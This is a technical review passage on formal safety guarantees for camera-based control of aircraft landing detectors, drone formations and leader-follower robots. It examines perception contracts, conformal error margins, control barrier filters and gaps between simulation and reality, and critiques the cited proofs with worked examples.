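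The draft limits the first issue to networks that learn from labelled data and don't change in service, which would include all the runway detectors described here. It also goes no higher than design assurance level C, which is for software whose failure would have major but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. A system that lands an aircraft without a pilot able to take over would normally need level A, so the first issue wouldn't cover it, though it might cover a system that only advises the pilot.

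The runway detectors in these studies are research systems, and none of the studies reports approval for use in flight. Valentin and colleagues state that their 2025 methods address only a fraction of the overall requirements and still need validation on real-world images.

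## Drone formations: perception error treated as rounding

Unlike cars and aircraft, which locate themselves against something fixed such as a lane or a runway, drones in a formation locate themselves against each other, so when one misjudges its position, the others react to the mistake. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, Hsieh and colleagues present what they describe as the first end-to-end formal analysis of such a system. Their 2022 preprint bounds how far the drones can stray from formation, and the final 2024 version uses a different proof that treats perception error as rounding.

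### Comparing two pictures of the ground

A leader and N followers fly in a chain, each with a camera pointing straight down. Each follower receives the picture that the drone ahead of it took at the same moment and compares it with its own. Software finds distinctive points in both pictures and matches those that show the same spot on the ground. From at least eight matches, it calculates how one camera is rotated relative to the other and in which direction it is displaced. It also needs the drone's altitude to calculate the distance between the cameras, because a small displacement at low altitude looks the same in the pictures as a large one at high altitude.

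These classical vision algorithms use no neural network, but the analysis treats them as a black box, so it would apply to a network in the same way. They estimate the relative position of the two drones as a distance r and a bearing θ. The model is two-dimensional, so it ignores differences in height.

### How errors spread

If every follower keeps its gap to within 0.5 m, the tenth follower can still be 5 m out of place relative to the leader. Errors also feed back when drones react to each other. In the preprint's main analysis, every drone observes all the others and sets its velocity by adding up the differences between the observed and desired relative positions. Using a Lyapunov function, Hsieh and colleagues showed that if each estimate is wrong by at most γ, all the relative positions eventually stay within

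b = γ √(n(n − 1)/2)

of their targets, where n is the number of drones. This is 2.4γ for four drones and 6.7γ for ten.

Tests of the bound in the simulator AirSim used three and four drones and several levels of fog, with ten runs per set-up. The distances sometimes came close to the bound but never crossed it. If fog makes b larger than the desired distance between two drones, the proof no longer rules out a collision.

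The preprint also did not prove an upper limit on how long the drones take to get into formation. Hsieh's working notes, *2 Research Directions and 2 Ideas* (2022), suggest treating the bounded perception error as a kind of rounding, so that existing results on rounded systems would provide that limit.

### Cells that grow with distance

The final version divides the possible positions of a follower into cells, like the fields of a dartboard centred on the drone ahead. The cell centres lie at M evenly spaced bearings and at distances that are powers of a fixed number a > 1. A quantiser, Q, replaces each position with the centre of its cell, and the controller uses only this rounded value. The perception contract for the formation requires the estimated position to be in the same cell as the true position. When it is, the controller gives the same command it would give with perfect perception.

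For a drone at the centre of a cell, at distance r, the estimated distance r̂ must satisfy

|log r̂ − log r| ≤ 0.5 log a

With a = 1.2, estimates from about 9.1 to 11.0 m are acceptable when r = 10 m, but only those from 2.3 to 2.7 m are when r = 2.5 m. The bearing may be wrong by up to half a step, or 5° if there are 36 bearings. The cells grow with distance, which suits this vision system because its errors do too.

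### Matching a known averaging algorithm

*Quantized consensus* (Kashyap, Başar and Srikant, 2007) studies networks in which each node holds a whole number and can exchange values only with its neighbours. Its algorithms bring every node's value to the average, or as close to it as whole numbers allow. One application is dividing tasks among processors.

In the formation, each gap plays the part of a node. Its number z counts how many cells the distance is above its target, so z = −2 means two cells too short. At each step, the system picks two gaps i and j at random and updates them:

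zᵢ′ = zᵢ + round(ω(zⱼ − zᵢ))

zⱼ′ = zⱼ + round(ω(zᵢ − zⱼ))

The weight ω lies between 1/2 and 3/4. The lower limit makes two values that differ by one swap places, and the upper limit makes values with a larger difference move closer together. The swaps carry a surplus along the chain until it meets a deficit. ω also must not be a fraction whose denominator is even in lowest terms, because a product could then fall exactly halfway between two whole numbers and the two changes might not cancel. Under these conditions, the total of all the z values never changes. If it starts at zero, the values can only settle at z = 0 for every gap, which is the target formation. The same rule applies to bearings.

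The pairs have to be chosen at random. Kashyap and colleagues give an example with three connected nodes holding 1, 2 and 3, where choosing pairs in a fixed rotation only swaps the values and never evens them out.

In an example from Hsieh and colleagues, three drones fly in a line with gaps of 0.8 m and 2.5 m. With a = 1.2, these distances round to 1.2⁻¹ and 1.2⁵. If both gaps should be 1.44 m, or 1.2², the first is three cells too short and the second three cells too long. With ω = 0.6, the first exchange moves four cells from the second gap to the first, leaving gaps of 1.73 m and 1.20 m. The second exchange moves one cell back, and both gaps are then 1.44 m.

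### The three theorems

Hsieh and colleagues prove three theorems by showing that the rounded formation follows the averaging algorithm step for step. In the table, r* is a gap's target distance, and d_min and d_max are the safe limits.

| Theorem | Guarantee | Starting condition |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The drones reach the target formation | The rounded distances have the same product as the target distances, and the rounded bearings have the same sum as the target bearings |
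| Safe distances | Every gap stays between d_min and d_max | As above, and for every gap Q(d_min)/(smallest r*) < Q(r)/r* < Q(d_max)/(largest r*) |
| Expected time | The average number of steps is at most (Δ²/8) × N(N² − 1)(N − 1)/4 | Both of the above |

The first condition is restrictive because exchanges can only move error from one gap to another. In one of the preprint's simulations, three drones in a line with 6 m gaps formed a triangle with 5 m sides. The new controller couldn't do this with a = 1.2. Both gaps would be one cell too long, and because their errors would be equal, the controller would leave them unchanged.

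The condition on bearings is also flawed, because it counts a full turn as zero. Suppose two followers should be in a line north of the leader but start in a line to the south. Each bearing is wrong by 180°, so the errors add up to 360° and the start meets the condition. But both gaps have the same error, so the drones never move, and the convergence theorem is false for this start. Requiring every bearing error to be under 90° and the errors to add up to exactly zero would be enough, provided the controller always turns the shorter way.

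The second condition is stricter when the target gaps are uneven. With safe limits of 0.5 m and 5 m and two target gaps of 1.44 m, a gap may start up to five cells too short or six too long. If the targets are 0.7 m and 3.0 m instead, it may start at most one cell too short or two too long. For these targets, the theorem doesn't cover starting gaps of 1.2 m and 1.73 m, which are well inside the safe limits and have the right product, because each is three cells from its target.

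### How long it takes

In the time bound, N is the number of gaps and Δ is the larger of M − 1 and the number of cells between d_min and d_max. With five drones (N = 4) and Δ = 10, reaching the formation takes at most Δ²N/8 = 50 useful exchanges, meaning those between values that differ by at least two. The expected wait for each is at most (N² − 1)(N − 1)/4 = 11.25 steps. The expected total is therefore at most 562.5 steps, or a little over nine minutes at one exchange a second.

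When a = 1.2, safe limits of 2 m and 12 m are ten cells apart, but Δ = 10 also allows at most 11 bearings, about 33° apart. Using 36 bearings raises Δ to 35 and the bound to about 6,900 steps. Keeping Δ at 10 but doubling the number of gaps from four to eight raises the bound to 11,025 steps.

These are upper limits on an average, and a typical run may be much shorter. *An Upper Bound on the Convergence Time for Quantized Consensus* (Shang, Cuff and colleagues, 2014) proves a bound for similar algorithms that grows in proportion to N³ log N on any fixed connected network, compared with roughly N⁴ here. Those algorithms select pairs slightly differently, so the result doesn't apply here unchanged.

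### Measuring the error in AirSim

To choose the cell size, Hsieh and colleagues placed one drone at the origin of a simulated neighbourhood and the other at 10,000 random positions between 2 and 20 m away. They found the bounds that contain 99% and 90% of the estimates. The estimated distances scatter more widely as the true distance grows, and accuracy drops suddenly beyond about 15 m, where the two pictures overlap so little that the software often finds fewer than eight matches.

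If the positions were spread evenly over the area, about 44% were more than 15 m away and only 5% were within 5 m. The 99% bound therefore mostly reflects distances at which the vision system is already failing. A formation with 5 m gaps might work with smaller cells, but that choice would rest on only about 530 samples.

Fog makes matching harder. For a pair of positions in a simulated mountain landscape, the software found only one match in the thickest fog but more in clearer air. Hsieh and colleagues repeated the sampling in the neighbourhood at five fog levels and calculated the cell size a for each. The cell size grew faster than exponentially with the fog level, and it grew more for the 99% bound than for the 90% bound.

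The researchers acknowledge that large enough cells make the safety condition impossible to meet. Suppose every gap should be 5 m and must stay between 2 m and 12 m. Once a exceeds about 1.8, the condition holds only if every gap starts in its target cell, so the theorem no longer covers any change of formation. Above about 5.8, the target cell extends past 12 m and no starting gaps meet the condition.

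### From 99% of samples to a whole flight

The theorems assume that every estimate is in the right cell, but the bound leaves out the worst 1% of samples. If errors were independent, 100 estimates in a row would all fall within the bound only about 37% of the time. Each exchange uses two gap estimates, so 562.5 steps need 1,125, and the chance that all of them would fall within the bound is about 1 in 81,000.

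The distance and bearing bounds each cover 99% of the samples, so as few as 98% may satisfy both. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance that 100 estimates all satisfy both bounds is 13%. If errors outside the bounds cluster, as they can in lane keeping, a flight without any is more likely than that.

Hsieh and colleagues respond that the contract should ideally hold for all the observed data, but that this could require cells too large to ensure safety. They chose cell sizes that compromise between fitting the data and ensuring safety, and claim only that the vision system matches the contract "with high probability". For a 95% chance that all 1,125 estimates comply, the miss rate would have to be at most about 1 in 22,000, and demonstrating that would take about 66,000 random samples without a miss. For robots that follow a leader by camera, Suganda and Hu instead use conformal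 prediction to set error margins that depend on the formation.

A single miss need not cause a collision, but it can have a lasting effect. In the equations, if the system reads a gap as one cell too long, the total of the z values changes by one. The averaging preserves totals, so it never removes this error. With four gaps, one will always be a cell away from its target, and swaps will keep passing the error from one gap to another, so the drones never come to rest.

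### Exact moves and instant messages

The proof also assumes that every move ends exactly at the centre of a cell. When a drone is at 10 m, its distance can be overestimated by almost 1 m before the estimate falls in the next cell. If it stops at 10.5 m, that margin shrinks to about 0.45 m, and at the far edge of the cell any overestimate falls in the next one. Most of the 10,000 sampled positions were not at cell centres, so the 99% bound shows that the estimates were within half a cell of the true distance, not that they were in the same cell. If true distances are spread evenly across a cell on the logarithmic scale, an estimate off by a quarter of the cell's width falls in the wrong cell a quarter of the time.

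Moving to the right place also involves more drones than those bordering the two gaps. Changing one gap without changing the later ones means shifting every drone further back by the same amount. If the fifth drone in a chain of 20 moves forward a metre, the 15 behind it must do the same.

Hsieh and colleagues assume that all drones take their pictures at the same moment and exchange the extracted features instantly, which they call an idealisation. They argue that a fixed delay limits how much the relative positions can change, and that this change can be counted as part of the perception error. This works better at long range. If two drones move at 2 m/s relative to each other and the delay is 0.2 s, the extra error is 0.4 m. At 10 m, this is less than half the error permitted with a = 1.2, but at 2.5 m it is more than the contract allows on either side.

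### Collisions outside the safe set

The safe set limits only the distance between consecutive drones, so a simple manoeuvre can lead to a collision even with perfect perception. Suppose a leader and two followers fly in a line with 5 m gaps, and the target is a triangle with 5 m sides. Both bearings start at 60°, and the targets are 0° and 120°. With 36 bearings and ω = 5/7, which the rules allow, the first exchange moves the bearings 90° in opposite directions, to −30° and 150°. These bearings are exactly opposite, so the second follower is sent to the leader's position.

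Both gaps are still 5 m, so this state meets the theorem's safety condition. With ω = 0.6, the same exchange leaves the second follower 3.4 m from the leader. The preprint's bound covered every pair of drones, but it applied to a different controller. The final paper reports no simulated flights with the new controller, though such flights might have revealed the problem.

The theorem also does not cover distances between steps. When the first follower's bearing changes by 90°, a straight path relative to the leader starts and ends 5 m from the leader but comes within about 3.5 m in between. This would violate a minimum safe distance of 4 m.

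*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) proves that drones in a swarm of any size stay a minimum distance apart, as long as each drone can find a move that satisfies its constraints. But the proof assumes that the drones sense positions exactly, and it would need an added bound on sensing error. *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) flies real drones under rules that keep the leader in the camera's view, but it takes their positions from a motion-capture system and leaves camera measurements to future work.

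## Leader and follower robots: a safety filter with statistical error margins

The drone theorems require every estimate to fall in the right cell. Suganda and Hu instead measure how large a vision system's errors get and keep the robot at least that far from the safety limits. Their wheeled robot follows a leader and estimates the leader's distance and direction with a camera that records colour and depth.

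### Keeping the leader in view

The follower's state consists of the distance L from its camera to the leader, the bearing φ (the leader's angle from the camera's pointing direction) and the leader's heading relative to the line between them. Software estimates the distance by tracking a box around the leader in the colour image and averaging the depth readings inside it. A neural network trained on 200,000 images estimates the bearing by sorting each image into one of 21 classes about 4.4° apart, so even the right class can be off by up to about 2.2°. The follower measures its own heading with motion sensors, and the leader sends its heading and commands by radio.

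The camera covers 43.5° to either side, and the leader must stay between 0.3 m and 3 m away. Leaving this region counts as a safety failure because the follower receives radio messages about how the leader is moving but not where it is. A follower that cannot see the leader steers by a wrong position and may turn even further away. In *Distributed Perception Aware Safe Leader Follower System via Control Barrier Methods*, Suganda, Tran and colleagues (2024) simulated this with an earlier version of the system. When they commanded the follower to move from behind the leader to its side, a controller that did not account for the camera's limits lost sight of the leader, and the formation became unstable.

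### Barrier functions and safety filters

A control barrier function h gives every state a number that is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. For the left edge of the view, h can be the angle between the leader and that edge, 43.5° − φ. The state stays safe if h never falls too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

Suganda and Hu set γ to 3 per second. A leader 20° inside the edge may then drift towards it at up to 60° per second, a leader 2° inside at up to 6° per second, and a leader at the edge may not drift outwards at all. As long as the condition holds, h stays above h(0)e^(−3t) and never becomes negative.

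A safety filter enforces this condition. An ordinary controller computes a speed and a turn rate that would bring the follower to its place in the formation. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the controller's that satisfies the condition for all four limits: left, right, near and far. If the controller's command already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

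The calculation is only as accurate as the state estimate it uses. Suppose the leader's centre is 45° to the left, 1.5° out of view, and the network reports 42° because part of the leader is still visible. The true h is −1.5°, but the filter calculates +1.5° and lets the leader drift outwards at up to 4.5° per second. Subtracting an error margin of 4° from the calculated value would give −2.5°, and the filter would turn the robot towards the leader.

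### The worst-case version

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced a barrier condition for a system whose estimate x̂ may be wrong by up to ε. In simplified notation, the command u must satisfy

dh/dt + γh ≥ ε(c₁ + c₂|u|)

The filter evaluates the left side at the estimated state. The constants c₁ and c₂ limit how much that side can change when the state changes, so the condition holds at the true state too. The required margin grows with the size of the command, because an error in the state also makes the effect of the command uncertain. Developers can also use the condition to calculate how large an error the system can tolerate in each state and where the network needs more training images.

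Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. A program estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a fixed camera's images. With an assumed error bound of ε = 0.2, the robust filter kept the Segway in its safe set, while an ordinary filter did not. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the theorem didn't strictly cover that run. Dean and colleagues also estimated the constants from a grid of sampled states, which can miss the steepest changes.

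### A margin for each group of states

Such a worst-case bound is hard to obtain for a neural network, and one bound for all states makes the robot too cautious when the leader is in the middle of the picture. Suganda and Hu found that errors are much larger near the edges of the view. They therefore use Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the data into groups and calculates a separate conformal bound for each. (The name refers to the painter's rectangles.)

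A state's group depends on the smallest of its four barrier values, with distances in metres and angles in radians. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for bearing and distance. If a state's bearing and distance put it in different groups, it belongs to the riskier one.

| Group | Smallest barrier value | Bearing from centre | Distance | Permitted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Below 0.1 | Over 38° | Below 0.4 m or over 2.9 m | 1% |
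| Medium risk | 0.1 to 0.45 | 18° to 38° | 0.4–0.75 m or 2.55–2.9 m | 10% |
| Low risk | At least 0.45 | Up to 18° | 0.75–2.55 m | 45% |

The software picks the group from the estimated state, since the follower doesn't know the true one. As in the Mountain Car experiment, each group's margin is based on the largest error in that group from each calibration run. If all 450 runs enter the high-risk group, its margin is the 447th smallest of these errors, and only three runs exceed it. The low-risk margin is the 249th smallest, and 201 runs exceed it.

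If the margin changed suddenly at the border between two groups, the filter's commands would jump. The margin therefore shrinks gradually over the first 0.12 units on the safer side of each border, so it is never smaller than the one calibrated for the current group. The filter subtracts this margin from every barrier function.

The theorem states that the leader stays within all four limits for the whole run with probability at least

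1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)

where δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the permitted error rates. The sum, known as a union bound, allows for the case in which the failures never coincide. With rates of 1%, 10% and 45%, the guarantee is 44%. The theorem assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, that the estimated starting state is inside the limits even after subtracting the margins, and that the filter finds a command at every moment.

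A second version adds only the rates of the groups that a run enters, so a run entirely in the low-risk group gets a guarantee of 55%. This version doesn't quite follow from the calibration, because each margin comes from all the runs that enter a group, and runs that enter only that group may have different errors. The problem doesn't affect the 44%.

### The simulated trials

Suganda and Hu tested the filter in the simulator Gazebo, with one leader and one follower on an oval track. The leader's path took it from the centre of the follower's view towards the edge. They ran 100 trials of each method. The small uniform margin came from low-risk data at an error rate of 45%, and the large one came from high-risk data at an error rate of 1%.

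| Margin | Successful trials | Main reported cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Ignored vision errors |
| Small, the same everywhere | 23% | Margin too small near the limits |
| Large, the same everywhere | 73% | No command satisfied the filter |
| Separate for each group | 95% | – |

The difference between the best two methods is too large to attribute to chance. At 95% confidence, the success rate is between about 89% and 98% with grouped margins and between about 63% and 81% with the large uniform margin. The follower with grouped margins also kept its place in the formation more accurately. For the other methods, the reported accuracy covers only successful trials, and the follower without a margin succeeded in four.

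### From 44% to 95%

The guarantee is much lower than the measured success rate, mainly because of the low-risk group. The theorem counts every error above the margin as a failure, but most such errors are harmless when the leader is near the centre of the view. If the test runs resembled the calibration runs, about 45 of the 100 would have had errors above the low-risk margin. Only five runs failed, so at least 40 of those 45 would have succeeded.

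The union bound explains less of the difference. Even if every run that exceeded another margin also exceeded the low-risk margin, the guarantee would rise only from 44% to 55%.

A different calculation could give a much better guarantee from the same data. In the low-risk group, the estimate is always at least 0.45 inside the limits, so the true state can be unsafe only if the error exceeds 0.45. If none of the 450 runs had an error that large in that group, the chance of one in the next run would be at most 1 in 451. Using this figure instead of the 45% would raise the guarantee to about 89% without changing the filter.

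Suganda and Hu's error measure also makes the margins larger than necessary. They combine the errors in distance, bearing and the leader's relative heading into one number and subtract it from every barrier. A distance error of 0.3 m alone therefore takes 0.3 radians, or 17°, off each side of the camera's view. The bearing error also counts twice, because the software uses the bearing to calculate the relative heading. If the other measurements are exact, a 5° bearing error becomes a 7.1° margin. Separate margins for distance and bearing would avoid both problems, but would require dividing the permitted error rate further.

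### Calibrating a controller that doesn't exist yet

The calibration runs should use the same controller as the new run, but they cannot use the final filter because its margins come from those runs. Suganda and Hu don't say which controller they used for calibration.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, show how badly this can go wrong. In their example, the state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that a positive command u raises x, but in the real system it lowers x:

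Model: dx/dt = u

Reality: dx/dt = −(1 + x)u

The calibration controller always applies u = −0.3, which in reality raises x, so every run is safe. The 90% bound on the model's error over two seconds is about 1.34. A filter with this margin calculates that x must go up and applies a positive command, which pushes x down. Every run then exceeds the error bound and leaves the safe set, even though the bound was correct for the calibration controller.

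The example is deliberately extreme, and its errors come from a model of motion rather than a camera. But a camera creates the same circular dependence, because the margin changes which images the robot sees. Using a separate margin for each group reduces this effect, since how often the robot enters each group then matters less. Some of the effect remains, because the network has more chances to make a large error near the edge of the view if the filter keeps the robot there for twice as long.

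As a remedy, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repeat the calibration with each new filter and add an allowance for the next change. If r is the current margin and q is the error bound measured with it, the new margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

κ limits how much the error can change per unit change in the margin. Suppose r = 0.20 and κ = 0.25. If the new runs give q = 0.15, the margin can fall to 0.16, but if they give q = 0.25, it must rise to 0.267. When κ is below 1/3, repeated updates bring the margin close to a value that new runs with that margin reproduce. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) introduced the same approach for robots whose surroundings react to them.

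Applying this to the leader and follower would be difficult. The usual calculation of κ assumes that small changes in the controller's path have small effects, but the bearing network's output jumps from one class to the next. The version with a confidence level for the particular calibration set would also need about 15,000 runs per update at 95% confidence and the high-risk group's error rate of 1%. A simpler check would be to record a few hundred new runs with the finished filter and count how often the errors exceed each margin.

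### When no command is safe enough

The theorem applies only if the filter always finds a command, and with the large uniform margin it often found none. The follower succeeded in only 73% of runs. Had the filter always found a command, the theorem would guarantee success in at least 97% of runs, even if the errors exceeded the margin in 1% of runs in each of the three groups.

Suppose the margin is 0.3 radians and the leader appears 0.1 radians inside the edge of the view. The adjusted barrier value is −0.2, so the leader must move back towards the centre of the view at at least 0.6 radians (34°) per second. The follower may be unable to turn that fast, especially if the leader is moving outwards or the distance limits require a different speed. Grouped margins make this less common by leaving more room in the middle of the view, but Suganda and Hu don't prove that a solution always exists.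 Near the edge, the grouped margin comes from the same kind of data and the same error rate as the large uniform margin.

Engineers often add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate its condition in exchange for a large penalty. Dean and colleagues describe this option, and *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* adopts it for drones. The filter then always returns a command, but the safety proof doesn't cover the moments when it uses the slack.

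### Estimates that jump

The proof also has a gap in how it connects the filter to the robot's motion. The filter predicts how the adjusted barrier will change, assuming the estimate follows the equations of motion. Suganda and Hu conclude from this that the adjusted barrier never becomes negative. But the estimate doesn't follow those equations, because it also changes whenever the vision error changes.

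With 21 classes, the bearing estimate can stay constant while the leader moves and then jump by 4.4°, or 0.077 radians. An outward jump of that size lowers an adjusted barrier value of 0.05 to −0.027, even if the margin is unchanged and the filter's command was correct. The error may still be within its margin, but the theorem's argument no longer proves that the leader is in view.

In the 2024 version, Suganda and colleagues smoothed the estimates by adding 55% of each new estimate to 45% of the previous result. This would turn a jump of 4.4° into steps of 2.4°, 1.1° and so on. The smoothed estimate would still not follow the equations of motion, and it would lag behind when the leader really moved.

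Suganda and Hu allow for the error in the barrier's value but not for the error in its rate of change. The older worst-case condition of Dean and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies to the rate of change at the true state. Using Suganda and Hu's conformal margins in that condition could solve the problem but would make the robot more cautious. *Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) addresses the error more directly by comparing the whole barrier condition at the estimated and true states and calibrating a margin for the difference.

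In a separate error, the printed equation for the bearing leaves out the follower's own rotation. If the leader is straight ahead, 1 m from the camera, and the follower turns at 10° per second, the leader moves across the follower's view at about 12.5° per second, but the equation gives 2.5° per second. This may be only a misprint, since the 2024 paper and the drone paper both include the missing term. If the simulation used the equation as printed, the filter underestimated how quickly a turn could take the leader out of view.

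### Longer chains and real robots

With two followers, the 44% guarantee becomes useless, because each follower may fail in 56% of runs and the two rates add up to more than 100%. Even with the improved figure of 89%, the guarantee would be 78% for two followers and 45% for five. If ten followers are to stay in view of their leaders with 95% probability, each may fail in only 0.5% of runs. Dividing that 0.5% equally among three groups requires at least 599 calibration runs that enter each group, and the margins would probably be larger than the present ones. Larger margins would make the filter fail to find a command more often.

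In a longer chain, the second follower watches a robot that makes its own perception errors and corrections, so its view may differ from the first follower's view of a leader on a planned path. Calibration for a chain would therefore need data from runs with the whole chain moving. Suganda and colleagues simulated three robots in 2024 and found that the last one was particularly vulnerable to disturbances from those ahead. It failed almost immediately without a safety filter but kept the robot ahead in view with one. That filter had no error margins, so the result doesn't test the statistical guarantee.

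Neither of these studies used physical robots, but *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* tested its safety filter on real drones. The filter used six barrier functions, one each for the near, far, left, right, upper and lower limits of the camera's view. When the desired formation would have put the leader out of view, the filter changed the follower's commands for about 24 seconds and kept the leader inside the limits, while a follower without the filter violated them. The drones faced real air resistance and communication delays, but they didn't navigate by camera, so the experiments didn't include the vision errors that the conformal margins are meant to cover.

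## What happens to the guarantees on real cameras

Most of the guarantees described so far were tested only in a simulator. On a real road or runway, a physical camera replaces the model that produced the images, and the light, weather and place may differ from those in which the network's errors were measured. The vehicle's true state is also unknown during operation, so the vehicle can't compute the error in its estimate.

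Suppose the toy car's proof relies on a perception error of at most 0.3 m, measured on simulated images of a dry road at noon. A real lens might add 0.1 m to that error and a wet road another 0.2 m. The car could not detect either increase, because calculating the error requires the true offset. The two problems need separate remedies, since even a perfect camera model would leave the network's behavior in untested weather unknown.

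### From one simulator to another

*LARD 2.0* does not test the same runway detector on both simulated and real images, which would be the most direct way to measure the difference between them. The original LARD data set includes hand-labelled images from real landing videos, but the new benchmark scores detectors only on synthetic images. It does measure how well a detector trained on one source of images works on another.

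The images come from five tools, which all render the same aircraft positions. ArcGIS and Bing Maps lay satellite pictures over the terrain, X-Plane and Flight Simulator draw three-dimensional models, and Google Earth Studio combines both methods. Half of the airports are for training and half for testing, so no detector is tested on runways it was trained on.

The researchers trained 11 detectors with the same architecture: one on each source, one on each combination of four sources, and one on all five. The X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane images but poorly on all the others. The ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors worked reasonably well on each other's images and less well on images with three-dimensional scenery. The best single-source detector was trained on Google Earth Studio images, and the best detector overall was trained on all five sources. The detectors trained on four sources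 did almost as well, even on images from the source left out of their training.

Several of the taxiing and landing studies used X-Plane images. A perception network and a surrogate both trained on them can agree closely while relying on features found only in X-Plane. The result for four sources is more encouraging, because a real camera is also a source the detector hasn't seen. Training on several simulators narrows the gap, provided that real images differ from the synthetic ones no more than the synthetic ones differ from each other.

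That assumption is optimistic. All the images show good weather, and the researchers discarded those with badly degraded or missing runway markings. Of nearly 150,000 planned images, about 110,000 remained. Removing these rendering faults makes sense for training, but it leaves few images for testing how well a detector works when runway paint is worn.

The benchmark's scores are also hard to relate to a landing proof. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is a large enough share of the area they cover together. At the 50% threshold, a detector trained and tested on runways within the operational design domain (ODD) scores 0.967 out of 1, but a box of the right size can be shifted sideways by a third of its width and still pass. That may be good enough for cropping the image, but it doesn't bound the position error.

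The runway coordinates also introduced errors. Positions in the public database the researchers started from were typically a few metres off, and repainting can move the markings. The same coordinates also correspond to slightly different places in each tool, so the researchers had to remeasure the runway corners for every source.

This problem would also affect a real landing system, because it calculates the aircraft's position from known corner coordinates. If a 3 m error at one corner makes a 45 m wide runway 48 m wide in the database, the simple width calculation gives a distance of 1,067 m instead of the true 1,000 m, even with a perfect detector.

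### Bounding the difference between a model and a simulator

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, compute a bound on a difference of another kind. They start with a simple mathematical model f that predicts a robot's next state, and a detailed simulator f̂ that includes random effects w such as imperfect motors. They look for a function γ that satisfies

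|E[f̂(x, u, w)] − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

for every state x and command u. E stands for the average over the random effects.

To find γ, they run the simulator 1,000 times from each sampled state and command, and compare the average result with the model's prediction. They fit a function that lies above all these differences, then add margins for the states between samples and for the limited number of runs. A controller designed for the simple model can then treat γ as a bounded disturbance.

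They tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. With a controller from their earlier method, which ignored the random effects, 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting state ended in a collision, compared with none for the new controller. The theorem's 95.95% guarantee covers only the average path. If that path passes 20 cm from a wall and the runs scatter by 30 cm to either side, many runs would hit the wall even though the average path is safe.

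According to the published numbers, the model robot moves at most 0.01 units in one time step of 0.01 s, but γ allows its position to differ by about 0.11 units. No controller can guarantee progress if a disturbance that large may push the robot back at every step. Sangeerth and colleagues omit the details of the controller's design, so it isn't clear how they avoid this problem.

Neither f nor f̂ models a camera, so the method does not cover images. It narrows the difference between a simple model of motion and a simulator, and assumes the simulator is close to reality. The researchers leave measurements on real robots to future work.

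The idea could be adapted to perception. Suppose that, at the same true state, the network's estimates from real and simulated images differ by at most d. The error on real images is then at most the error bound for simulated images plus d. For the toy car with the bound 0.1 + 0.5|x|, d = 0.1 m would raise the limit on its offset from 0.2 m to 0.4 m.

Measuring d would require real images taken at known positions. Mitra and colleagues say such data are easy to obtain in simulation and more expensive, though still reasonably accessible, in controlled experiments with instruments.

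### Conditions outside the sample

Even a bound measured with a real camera holds only for conditions like those in the sample, and the drone and landing studies showed that fog and low sun can make a large difference.

Errors on real roads can also be tied to particular places. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) refers to social media posts in which Tesla owners showed their own cars repeating mistakes that had led to fatal accidents. The posts are anecdotal, and the cars' driving systems had no formal proof of this kind to refute. But an error that recurs whenever a car passes the same spot affects a driver who takes that route every day, even though it may hardly change an average over many roads.

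*LARD 2.0* provides some evidence about views just outside a stated domain. Its domain limits the aircraft's position and angles. The researchers also define a margin around the domain, where at least one of these values exceeds its normal range but stays within twice the limit. They trained one detector only on runways in the domain and another on runways in both the domain and the margin.

| Training | Score in the domain | Score in domain and margin | Runways found in the margin |
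|---|---|---|---|
| Domain only | 0.697 | 0.650 | 4,632 of 8,178 |
| Domain and margin | 0.627 | 0.694 | 7,808 of 8,178 |

The scores are averages over several overlap thresholds. The detector trained only on the domain still found 57% of the runways in the margin. Adding the margin to the training data raised that share to 95%. The second detector scored lower in the domain partly because the scoring counts every runway it finds in the margin as a false detection. When the researchers allowed for this, the two detectors scored 0.688 and 0.698.

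Training beyond the limits of the ODD is therefore a low-effort precaution against small departures from it, but it requires developers to know how conditions will differ from the ODD. The margin in this study only widens the range of approach geometries, so it provides no protection against rain or darkness.

### Measuring how well a model fits a new place

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* adds a check for new environments to the kind of Markov model used for taxiing. The researchers replace each error probability in the model with an interval, and a model checker computes the highest probability of failure over all values in those intervals. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely the true error probabilities there are to lie inside the intervals.

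Suppose a car leaves its lane if the network misreads its position in two successive steps, and the network is wrong on 20 of 200 calibration images. The 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is 6.2% to 15.0%. At the upper end of that interval, the probability of two errors in a row is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.3%. The measured rate of 10% would give 1%.

Someone now collects 200 labelled images in another city. The method starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates this distribution with the new images. The conformance confidence is the share of the updated distribution between 6.2% and 15.0%. The table shows this confidence for different numbers of errors among the 200 images.

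| Errors in 200 new images | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 96% |
| 30 | 47% |
| 50 | Less than 0.1% |

The guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. With 20 errors, there is a 96% probability that the old model covers the new city, and if it does, the car leaves its lane in at most 2.3% of cases. With 30 errors, the limit is still 2.3%, but the probability that the model covers the city falls to 47%.

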